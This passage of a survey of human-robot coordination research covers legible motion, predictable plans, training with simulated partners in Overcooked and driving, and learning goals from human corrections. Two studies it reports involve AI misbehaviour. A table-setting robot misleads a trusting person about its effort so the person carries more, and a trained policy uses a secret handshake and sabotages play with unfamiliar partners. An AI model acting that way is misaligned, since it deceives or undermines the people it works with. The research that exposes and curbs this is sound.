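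If the hand swings out so that it is 10 centimetres further to the right at the same depth, it is still 25.5 centimetres from its own bottle but 35.4 from the other, and the probability rises to 0.73. The path is 7% longer, and an observer who already knew the goal would wonder why the arm was taking a detour.

### Exaggeration and its limit

To find such a path, the robot scores the whole movement by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal g*, with more weight on the early part:

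legibility(path) = (the sum over t of f(t) × P(g* | path up to t)) / (the sum over t of f(t))

A simple weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. In a four-second reach, the belief at the start then counts four times as much as the belief one second before the end.

The optimiser starts with the predictable path, finds the small shift of each point that would raise the score most, moves the path that way while keeping it smooth, and repeats. The path develops a swing to the right, without any instruction to exaggerate, because the swing makes the left bottle seem a less likely target. Bottles that are closer together need a wider swing. With three bottles in a row, the straight path to the middle one is already the most legible, because bending either way would suggest a neighbour. The swing can also take the arm closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect.

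Left alone, the optimiser may never stop. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with a common cost, the sum of squared speeds, a wider swing always improves the score in a two-goal scene. The trouble lies in the human model, which has the observer choose among the listed goals however odd the movement looks. A real observer will at some point conclude that the robot has broken down or wants something else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit the search:

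maximise legibility(path), subject to C(path) ≤ C_max

They call the permitted region a trust region, because the model of the observer can be trusted only inside it.

### What observers could tell

In the first experiment, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

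On a measure that combined speed with correctness, legible paths scored 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each.

HERB was an exception, because people found its legible path at least as expected as its predictable one. The researchers asked five more people what they thought the robot would do, and each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. Both formulas depend on C, so if C doesn't match how people expect a robot with that body to move, the robot's estimates of predictability and legibility will both be wrong.

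The second experiment varied the dot's limit, C_max, and collected 297 usable responses. Scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected them to fall at the loosest limit, 320. The drop appeared only when they showed 90 other people the first half of the movement and asked them to guess where the dot was heading. Those who saw the path with a limit of 320 were less confident in the right answer than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

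These people only watched, but Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion also improved performance, trust and comfort when people shared a physical task with a robot.

### Plans whose first steps give away the rest

Sometimes the goal is no secret and the person needs to know the order of the steps. If a robot is going to clear five objects from a table, its partner wants to know which comes third. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, which they first presented in 2016, call a plan *t-predictable* if an observer who has seen its first t actions can infer the others. With a Boltzmann-rational model of what the observer expects, the score is

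P(rest | first t actions) = exp(−β × cost(rest)) / (the sum of the same expression over every possible rest)

Suppose the most efficient route is 10 units long, and its first leg is 3. After that leg, two orders for the remaining stops are plausible, with lengths of 7 and 7.1. With β = 1, the observer gives the right one a probability of 0.52. A different first stop is 4 units away and also leaves 7, but the next-best continuation from there is 10. Going there first raises the probability to 0.95 and makes the route 10% longer. The planner can change the end of the plan as well as the beginning, whereas a robot arm moving legibly has to convey a fixed goal.

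In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit none, one or two of its five or six targets and then predicted the order of the others. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with how often people were right. People who saw one stop predicted best when the planner had optimised for one. People who saw two stops predicted better with the two-step planner than with the efficient one, but not significantly better than with the one-step planner. The two-step planner's odd first moves also annoyed people, especially those who saw too little of the plan for those moves to help them predict the rest.

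In an in-person test, 14 people steered a toy robot with a phone. A larger robot was switching off five power sources, and participants had to jam the sensors of the third, fourth and fifth before it reached them. The researchers included layouts that favoured each planner. People completed significantly more missions with the one-step planner than with the efficient one (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred it. They also rated it 0.87 points higher (standard error 0.21). The paper gives no success rates, so the size of the practical benefit is unclear.

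### Showing people a reward function

A passenger in a self-driving car would like to know how it will behave in traffic it hasn't met yet, and that depends on its reward function. Watching it drive may not help much. On an empty road, cautious and aggressive cars behave alike. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, have the car pick revealing situations and show what it would do in them. It drives no differently from usual, and chooses the situations E₁ to Eₙ that maximise

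P(θ_R | the car's best behaviour in E₁, …, Eₙ)

An observer who reasoned perfectly would rule out every reward function under which the behaviour was even slightly suboptimal, so the algorithm needed only one example. Real people can't distinguish a perfect path from a nearly perfect one, so the researchers also tried five models of approximate observers. In the most successful model, the observer keeps any reward function whose best path stays within a set distance of the path shown.

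In the tests, people picked which of four paths fitted the car's style in each of six new situations. Across all conditions, 242 people passed the attention check. They learned better from examples chosen with the most successful model than from the single "perfect" example (p = 0.025), but not clearly better than from eight random ones (p = 0.23).

The answers suggested that this happened because people who had seen the car merge only ahead of others assumed it always would. They did worse on the opposite case than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples until every type of manoeuvre appeared, the chosen set did beat the random one, at p = 0.049 before correcting for multiple comparisons. This is weak support for the algorithm, but there is stronger evidence that people need to see both sides of a trade-off.

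### A separate term or a better model of the person

Most of these robots communicate because a designer put communication into the objective. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) uses the usual form, a weighted sum of the plan's cost and how far the plan departs from what the person expects. This is easy to compute, but someone has to choose the weight, and the objective rewards communication whether or not anybody uses the information.

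Dragan regards the separate legibility term as a stopgap. If the robot's planner correctly predicted how people's beliefs affect their actions, it would communicate whenever that served the task. In the two-bottle example, suppose the hand moves at 10 centimetres a second and a wrong guess at the halfway point delays the pair by 5 seconds. Swinging out reduces the probability of a wrong guess by 0.14, which saves 0.7 seconds on average but adds 0.4 seconds of movement, so the robot should swing out. If nobody else is reaching for anything, it should go straight, whereas a fixed legibility term would produce the same swing even in an empty room. The better model needs much more computation because the planner has to track the person's belief as well as the physical world.

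In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) built such planners using a model of a trusting person, who assumes that the robot never acts to create an impression. Communication emerged without a separate term, but some of it was misleading, which is a more serious problem.

In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't both bring plates at once. Each gains 1 for every plate on the table and loses θ times the square of the number of plates they carry in each round, to account for effort. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. If the person knows the robot's θ, the robot brings two plates each round and scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, while the person scores 4.

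Now suppose the person thinks the robot's θ could be anything from 0 to 1.5. The robot brings one plate. A robot with a low θ that wasn't managing impressions would have brought two, so the trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it, estimates θ at 0.67 and fetches two plates in the second round. The robot now earns 2.8 and the person only 2. A fully rational person who started with the same wide range would also fetch the plates. A fully rational person would avoid being misled only if they already believed the robot's θ was probably low.

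Whether a robot is honest therefore depends on whose reward it maximises, not on how well it models people. The honest outcome is worth 6.4 to the robot and the person together and the misleading one 4.8, so a robot that maximised the sum would carry all four plates. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) makes the related point that a shared reward already gives a person an indirect incentive to signal to a robot. Dragan's position therefore looks right when the robot and the person share an objective, and the separate term is then an approximation that takes less computation. When their objectives differ, as on a road, a term that rewards accurate beliefs also restrains the robot from exploiting false ones.

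### Recent trials of motion and displays

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. The last column below shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart.

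| What the robot signalled | Competence, on a 9-point scale | Seconds of clear passage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 |
| Its destination | 4.62 | 0.08 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 |
| Whichever passing arrangement was emerging | 5.75 | 1.63 |

Signalling the destination brought no benefit. Walkers could already see where the robot was going, and it signalled its destination by driving straight down the middle of the hallway. All three robots that signalled a side made people's walking smoother than the robot that signalled nothing, but only the two that adapted to the walker were rated more competent. So people seem to have valued the accommodation more than the signal. The robot's swerve also affects the number of seconds of clear passage, so that measure doesn't prove that anyone understood the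 swerve. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, participants gave similar answers for all five versions.

Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, but they walked more smoothly beside the robot that reinforced the emerging arrangement than beside the one that signalled nothing.

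Legible motion has done better where the person really is in doubt. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a robot helps someone steer towards one of two neighbouring objects and uses its movement to show which one it thinks they want. It adds a weighted legibility score to its measure of progress:

L(u) = log P(u | inferred goal) − log P(u | the likeliest other goal)

Here P(u | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would choose action u. In a simulation with 20 people, participants with ordinary assistance correctly named the robot's guess 54% of the time, barely above chance. Medium and high weights on L raised this to 96% and 99%, though some participants found the high weight too assertive. With a real arm and 15 people, legible help cut joystick effort by 27% but made each reach 12% longer. The study didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and the researchers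 warn that users might then find the arm harder to override. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to adjust legibility continuously, though so far only in simulated reaching.

A robot can also tell people what it intends to do. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) found in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* that spoken commands worked best, but many participants doubted the robot's explanations for its actions.

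*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to show people what an AI partner will do when it can't explain itself. The researchers trained a second network to predict the AI player's next three actions and drew them on the screen as arrows. The 87 participants played Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The arrows raised scores in four of five kitchens, even though the predictions were right only 60% to 87% of the time with human partners. Random arrows didn't help. The predicted arrows made no difference in the fifth kitchen, where one player could fill the pots and the other could serve without their paths crossing.

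## Training robots with simulated human partners

The planners in the last three sections each contain an explicit rule for how a person acts. A robot can also learn its policy by reinforcement learning, practising with a partner. Recent learners practise for between 30 million and 3 billion steps, which would take a human partner between 69 days and 19 years of non-stop play at five actions a second. Researchers therefore simulate the partner, but the policy may then work only with partners like the simulated one.

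### Two good conventions that clash

The easiest simulated partner to obtain is a copy of the learner. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. It suits competitive games because an opponent's mistakes do not hurt the learner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that plans for perfect play would score 3 against a perfect opponent, but scores 7 when its opponent slips. In the cooperative game, it would score 8 with a perfect partner, but scores 1 when its partner slips, because the mistake lowers both players' scores.

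Partners can also fail without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two cooks carry onions around a counter in the middle of a small kitchen. They deliver 10 soups if both walk clockwise and 10 if both walk anticlockwise, but only 2 if they walk in opposite directions and keep blocking each other. A learner that walks clockwise with probability p, paired with a copy of itself, delivers on average

10 − 16p(1 − p)

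When each partner walks clockwise with probability p = 0.5, the pair averages 6 deliveries. If chance pushes p slightly above 0.5, walking clockwise leads to more deliveries, so training raises p until it reaches 1 and the pair makes 10. Had p started slightly below 0.5, training would have lowered it to 0, with the same score. Either policy averages only 6 with people who are equally likely to walk in either direction.

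A policy that first watched which way its partner turned would do better with such people. If watching means delivering one fewer soup, the policy delivers 9 whichever way the partner goes. Self-play training wouldn't favor this policy, because two copies can deliver 10 without watching, and two copies that both wait might never start. Self-play alone also can't show how often people walk clockwise, but recordings of people could. If 95% did, always walking clockwise would deliver 9.6 soups on average, more than watching first.

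### Human proxies and real cooks

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game used in the previous section's arrow experiment. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup in a dish, which earns both of them 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as having to walk around a central counter in Coordination Ring or being unable to make a soup alone in Forced Coordination.

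The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and divided the recordings into two sets. On each set they trained a network to predict a person's next action from the current situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. One network served as a training partner. The other was the human proxy, which took the person's place in tests. (The developers of AssistanceZero, a system covered in a later section, also rely on a model of the person.)

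They compared several kinds of partner for the proxy:

- a self-play policy
- a policy from population-based training, where a group of policies practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst
- a policy that had practised with the cloned human
- the cloned human itself
- a planner that computed the best joint plan and replanned after every step, as in the perfect collaboration model
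- a planner that used the cloned human to predict its partner

The self-play and population-trained policies scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled even to match the cloned human, which only imitates. The policy trained with the cloned human did much better. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moves as efficiently as possible. The planner with a human model did well when that model was the proxy itself, but got stuck in loops when it was the other clone. A planner that treats its predictions as certain can therefore do badly when its human model is only slightly wrong.

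Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of three learned policies. The policy that practised with the cloned human scored significantly higher than the policies trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other policies in the other two. In some cases it also scored higher than two people playing together.

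The gap was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because people learn during a game, whereas the proxy didn't. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play policy always carried its soup out by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, and people could work this out and move. Such learning helps a rigid partner more than a flexible one, to which people hardly need to adapt. The study didn't test this explanation. Another likely reason is that the cloned human resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled new people, since both were networks trained in the same way on the same group of players.

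### A pool of different partners

Recording people is expensive, and a few dozen games can't cover everything they do. *Fictitious Co-Play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no recordings. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The designer first trains several self-play pairs separately, from different random starts, so that they may settle on different conventions. The designer also saves two earlier versions of each trained partner to stand in for less skilled people. These partners then stay fixed while a new policy practises with one after another, chosen at random.

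In the onion example, half of such a pool might walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. With this pool, a policy that always went one way would average 6 and a policy that watched first would get 9, so training now favours the policy that adapts.

The method depends on how varied the pool really is. Ten random starts may all lead to the same convention, and a simple measure of variety can mislead. Two policies that walk to the onions by different routes take different actions at almost every step, yet either could replace the other without any loss. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead count two conventions as different if they score badly together. They train each new policy π to maximise

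J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*)

Here J is the score of a pair, π* is the policy already in the pool that works best with π, and α sets how much the new policy gains by being incompatible.

A policy can earn this reward without cooking any differently. It can learn a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and score badly with others by sabotaging the game whenever its partner doesn't respond as a copy would. To prevent this, the researchers add practice games that begin with a random mix of moves by copies and other policies, then switch without warning to ordinary self-play. A policy that starts to sabotage after a failed handshake loses points in these games.

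In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, a policy trained with this pool scored 3.68 on average. A policy trained the same way but without the extra practice games scored 2.48, one trained using an older measure of variety scored 2.24, and one trained by plain self-play scored 2.08. People paired with an expert human scored 3.25. The new policy's advantage was clear over the other three policies (p < 0.001) but marginal over the human expert (p = 0.045). Participants also rated the new policy best on every survey question. They complained that the self-play policy blocked their way or just stood by the onions.

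### Partners who want something else

Every simulated partner in these pools is still trained to get the highest score. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a kitchen where onion and tomato soup both earn points but the tomatoes are further away. Every policy in their Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the policy trained with that pool adds an onion and makes the soup worthless.

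Their remedy is to give each practice partner its own hidden reward, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup:

R_w = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + …

They draw the weights at random. For each draw, one policy learns to maximise the hidden reward while another, playing with it, learns to maximise the real score. The researchers keep the hidden-reward partners that behave most differently from one another, add others trained on the real score, and train the final policy with the resulting pool of 36. They prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can produce it, but this leaves out people who adapt. The proof also allows any reward function, while the practical method covers only weighted sums of events that a designer has listed.

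With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new policy scored 278, while three earlier population methods scored between 16 and 23. The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the policies by helpfulness, then tried for the highest score. They preferred the new policy by a clear margin.

| When playing for a high score | New policy | Three earlier methods |
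|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with many kinds of order: score | 383 | 317 to 324 |
| Kitchen with distant tomatoes: score when the person preferred onions | 340 | 325 to 344 |
| Same kitchen: wrong ingredients added to a tomato soup, per game | 0.21 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Same kitchen: tomatoes correctly added to a tomato soup, per game | 1.41 | 0 |

The policy therefore helped people who wanted tomatoes and lost almost nothing with those who wanted onions. Much of this would not have been visible from scores alone, because a person who insists on tomatoes lowers the score even with an ideal helper. People have less to disagree about in kitchens with only onions, and in two of those three kitchens the methods scored about the same.

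Tests with proxies also failed to show the difference in two of the three onion kitchens, where the new policy did no better than the best earlier method. Yu and colleagues found that the cloned proxies reproduced only a narrow part of what people did, so proxies are a poor test of how well a policy copes with unusual partners.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A cloned human behaves more erratically than a copy of the learner, so practising with it exposes the learner to more situations. This exposure alone might explain the results, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, since population-based training and joint planning had also failed, but could not rule it out.

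Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested a version of this explanation on pairs of AI agents. They trained ten agents separately, but occasionally had them play one another and saved every tenth situation that arose in those games. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, but its games began from the saved situations, so it experienced problems that other agents cause without ever learning with another agent.

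| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

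Two of the five kitchens had no problem to begin with. In the other three, scores with unfamiliar agents rose sharply, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. The table supports this best for Forced Coordination. The support is weaker for Coordination Ring, where cooks have to agree on a direction and 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain.

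The study by Sarkar and colleagues suggests that the critique may apply to people as well. In games with the study's best policy, 20 of the 25 participants mostly followed the convention that self-play finds, yet the plain self-play policy scored lowest with people. Nobody followed one convention throughout, so the self-play policy probably failed more because people kept departing from its convention than because they had chosen a different one.

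Gessler and colleagues also built harder kitchens, in which cooks see only their surroundings and sometimes only one of them can see the recipe. Varied starts weren't enough in these kitchens. In one, where wrong dishes lose points, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with other agents. Varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −55. The cooks had to agree on what a signal meant, and seeing more situations didn't teach them how. No people took part, so the study shows what AI agents need to do well on the benchmark, but not how people would cope with the new kitchens.

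### Trials with people in 2026

Two studies have since tried to make training more varied and tested the results on people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) uses practice partners that lose reward for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular corner, so they have to find another way to do the job. A partner that avoids the plates is useless, so the method estimates how much avoiding each situation would lower the score, ΔV, and picks situations with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). As β rises during training, the method becomes less likely to pick situations that are harmful to avoid. The learner practises with these partners and with copies of itself, and receives the ordinary reward.

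Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The new method scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the highest rating, on a 7-point scale, for coordinating well as a team. The paper shows these results only in charts, but it gives exact scores for pairs of separately trained agents. In Coordination Ring, the new method scored 316 and the next best method scored 175. In Counter Circuit, the scores were 168 and 107.

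The November study starts from a 2025 finding by Jha and colleagues that self-play across many automatically generated kitchens produces a policy that works with new people, because the policy can't rely on one memorised route. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained only with varied environments can still learn arbitrary conventions. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, Jha's method scored about half as much with new partners and new goal positions as a method that varied both partners and environments.

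That combined method trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new policy then practises with these versions in generated kitchens. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after each step, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner's move. The trained policy adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion while one pot needed one more and a nearer pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearer pot and left the last onion for the partner to add. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to walk to the other pot and get at least one soup cooking.

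Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent trained with the combined method scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had not trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the one where they were tested. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The researchers again give the sizes of these differences only in charts. When they paired separately trained agents in 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

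Each new method performed best in its own study, but neither study tested the other's method. Kang and colleagues did test Jha's method, but they based its training kitchens on the five standard layouts, while Zhang and colleagues used a wide range of generated layouts. It is therefore unknown which of the two new methods works better with people.

### Policies written by language models

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could run their programs against copies and revise them, and had to choose the version most likely to work with an unfamiliar partner. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

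In the six harder kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built, the best of four earlier methods scored between 6 and 112 when separately trained agents played together. Programs written by the best language model in each kitchen scored between 137 and 218. Programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain all of these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones.

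The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models' programs scored higher with copies of themselves, but the gap between those scores and their scores with other partners was also larger. More capable models therefore didn't write programs that were easier to work with unless the objective mentioned unfamiliar partners.

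No people took part in these tests. The closest substitutes were bots that played Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Some bots were trained on human games, and another followed written conventions popular with human players. With the convention-following bot, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 out of 25, and 20.3 when the model had read the conventions. The best earlier method scored 5.6. With the bots trained on human games, reading the conventions lowered the score from 19.3 to 18.2, so a convention that some people write down may not suit others. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

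Language models may agree with one another partly because they learned from similar text. People also share much background knowledge, but it would take a study with people to find out whether they share enough of it with the models.

A language model can also write the practice partners. In *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a model describes different styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in filling pots, and turns each into a program. With new scripted partners, a learner that had practised with these programs took on all four main kitchen jobs in nearly equal shares, while the self-play learner never put an onion in a pot. In Overcooked, the new learner averaged 31 points with its least suitable partner, compared with 11 for the best alternative, but the standard deviation across five training runs was 45.

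### From game kitchens to roads

Overcooked is easier than a robot's work in several ways. A collision wastes a step and hurts nobody. Both players can usually see everything, and they know that they share a score. People also have time to learn a partner's habits, which may be why self-play did less badly with human players than with proxies. A driver who meets an automated car for five seconds at a junction doesn't have time to learn how it behaves. For home robots, the most relevant result from the game may be the failure in new kitchens, since homes have different layouts.

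Driving offers a more realistic test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 busy situations from recordings of real traffic, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming cars. The policy under test controls one car, and simulated road users drive the others. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, based on comfort, alignment with the lane and how well the car keeps to the lane's centre.

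One kind of simulated driver follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Another replays a recorded drive without reacting to anything. A third is a network that imitates recorded drivers. The rest are trained through self-play. One of these takes the weights of its own reward as an input, so researchers can make it aggressive, normal or cautious. These weights resemble the hidden preferences that Yu and colleagues gave their cooks.

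| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of self-play policy | 59 | 29 | 74 |
| Simple lane followers | 45 | 24 | 57 |
| Imitators of recorded drivers | 47 | 30 | 63 |
| Replayed recordings | 37 | 21 | 52 |
| Aggressive self-play | 46 | 21 | 53 |
| Normal self-play | 43 | 14 | 47 |
| Cautious self-play | 40 | 8 | 39 |

The self-play policy scores 59 in self-play traffic and 37 to 47 in other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to the drivers it trained with, but much of the drop may occur because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. In their table, the rule-based planner's average score also falls by about a third outside self-play traffic, compared with just over a quarter for the self-play policy, and the planner can't have overfitted in this way because it never trained with other drivers.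 In 1,000 randomly chosen situations, both scores fall by about 15%. A comparison with a policy trained among varied drivers, on the same roads, would separate the two explanations.

The self-play policy still beats the rule-based planner in every kind of busy traffic, so practising with copies of itself teaches it something useful about other drivers. The combined system uses the rule-based planner until every plan it proposes scores zero, then switches to the self-play policy. It does better than either one alone in all but the cautious traffic, where it scores about the same as the self-play policy. All of these drivers are simulated, and the pedestrians and cyclists only replay recorded movements.

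## Learning the objective from corrections, comparisons and the designer's own reward

In the video game Overcooked, the score defines success for every player. A robot carrying someone's coffee has no such score, so it has to learn from that person how they like it carried.

The oldest way to do so is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 and which gave Sadigh's merging car its model of other drivers. The designer usually supplies a list of *features*, such as path length and height above the table, and an algorithm works out from demonstrations how much each one matters:

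R(path; θ) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

Many sets of weights fit the same demonstration. If every weight is zero, for example, all paths are equally good, so the demonstrated one is among the best. The Boltzmann-rational model from the first section helps choose between these sets. Under all-zero weights, the person would have been equally likely to show any path, so the demonstration gives more support to weights that rate its path above the others.

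### Any signal as a choice

People also show what they want by grabbing the robot's arm, picking one of two videos or hitting the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single rule for learning from all of these. It treats whatever the person does as a choice c from a set of options C. Each option stands for some robot behaviour, ψ(c), and the person tends to choose options whose behaviour has a high reward:

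P(c | θ) = exp(β × R(ψ(c); θ)) / (the sum of the same expression over every option in C)

Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence about θ. To use the rule, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path they pick |
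| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Gives a stop command | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or finishing the planned path |

Suppose a robot arm has to carry coffee past a laptop, and it assigns equal probability to the owner minding and not minding if the coffee passes over the laptop. Going around is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0. Going over the laptop is worth 3 if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if they do. Let β = 1.

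If the robot shows both routes and asks which is better, an owner who minds picks the route around with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't mind picks it with probability 0.27. If the owner picks the route around, the robot's belief that the owner minds rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

If the arm instead sets off over the laptop and the owner stops it, the belief rises to 0.94. An owner who didn't mind would rarely give up a path worth 3 to have the robot stand still. If the owner does nothing, the belief falls to 0.22, because the robot treats that as a choice too. This second inference fails if the owner was out of the room, which is one of the errors covered in the next section.

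A demonstration of the route around, chosen from all three behaviours, raises the belief to 0.76. The demonstration also shows that the owner wants the coffee delivered, because standing still was an option. The comparison can't show this because both of its routes deliver the coffee.

If the signals are independent given θ, the robot can multiply their probabilities. If the owner picks the route around the laptop and later stops the arm over it, the robot's belief becomes 0.98.

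The rule also corrects some overly literal readings. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, people reward and punish robots according to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies across the shortest route but shows no wear, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

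### A push on the arm

Most robot arms that work near people use *impedance control*, which makes them give way like a spring when someone pushes them and then return to their original path. This keeps the contact gentle, but a person correcting a mistake has to push again every time the robot repeats it.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the full account of an alternative that they first published in 2017. The robot assumes that a person pushes because its objective is wrong. It works out the path that the push implies, by bending the planned path through the new position while keeping both ends fixed. Then it compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

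new θ = old θ + α × (features of the implied path − features of the planned path)

The learning rate α sets how much one push changes the weights. The robot then plans a new path with the updated weights and continues the task.

Suppose the robot carries a cup 40 centimetres above a table, through three evenly spaced points between its start and its goal. Its reward is θ times the sum of the cup's drops below 40 centimetres at the three points, minus the sum of the squared changes in height from each step, with heights measured in units of 10 centimetres. At first θ = 0, so the robot keeps the cup level.

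At the middle point, the person pushes the cup down by 10 centimetres. The bent path is 5 centimetres lower at the points on either side, for a total drop of 2 units. With α = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. The best path under the new weight passes through the three points at 32.5, 30 and 32.5 centimetres.

This path is lower at the outer points than the one the push implied, because the robot has learned to prefer lower heights along the whole path. A second push of the same size raises the weight to 2 and lowers the points to 25, 20 and 25 centimetres. The robot will also carry cups lower over other tables, which it would not do if it had only copied the bent path.

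This rule is fast enough to run while the person's hand is still on the arm because the robot keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief, and never acts just to learn more. In a small simulation where a fuller calculation was feasible, that calculation had a normalised regret (the reward lost through not knowing θ) of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the quick rule.

Clumsy pushes are a bigger problem, because someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also pull it towards themselves, and the robot then learns that they want it close. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that the push changed most. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup inwards had to correct this robot in an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. This method assumes that people correct one thing at a time.

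Ten people tested the basic method on a real arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot had the wrong objective for carrying a cup, so it let the cup tilt, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants corrected one robot that learned from their pushes and another that yielded to them without learning. They spent less effort and less time pushing the learning robot in all three tasks, and they preferred it.

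The researchers had chosen the right objective themselves and shown participants the path it produced. Each task also had only one unknown weight. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known objective by pushing, which is easier than conveying a preference they have never put into words.

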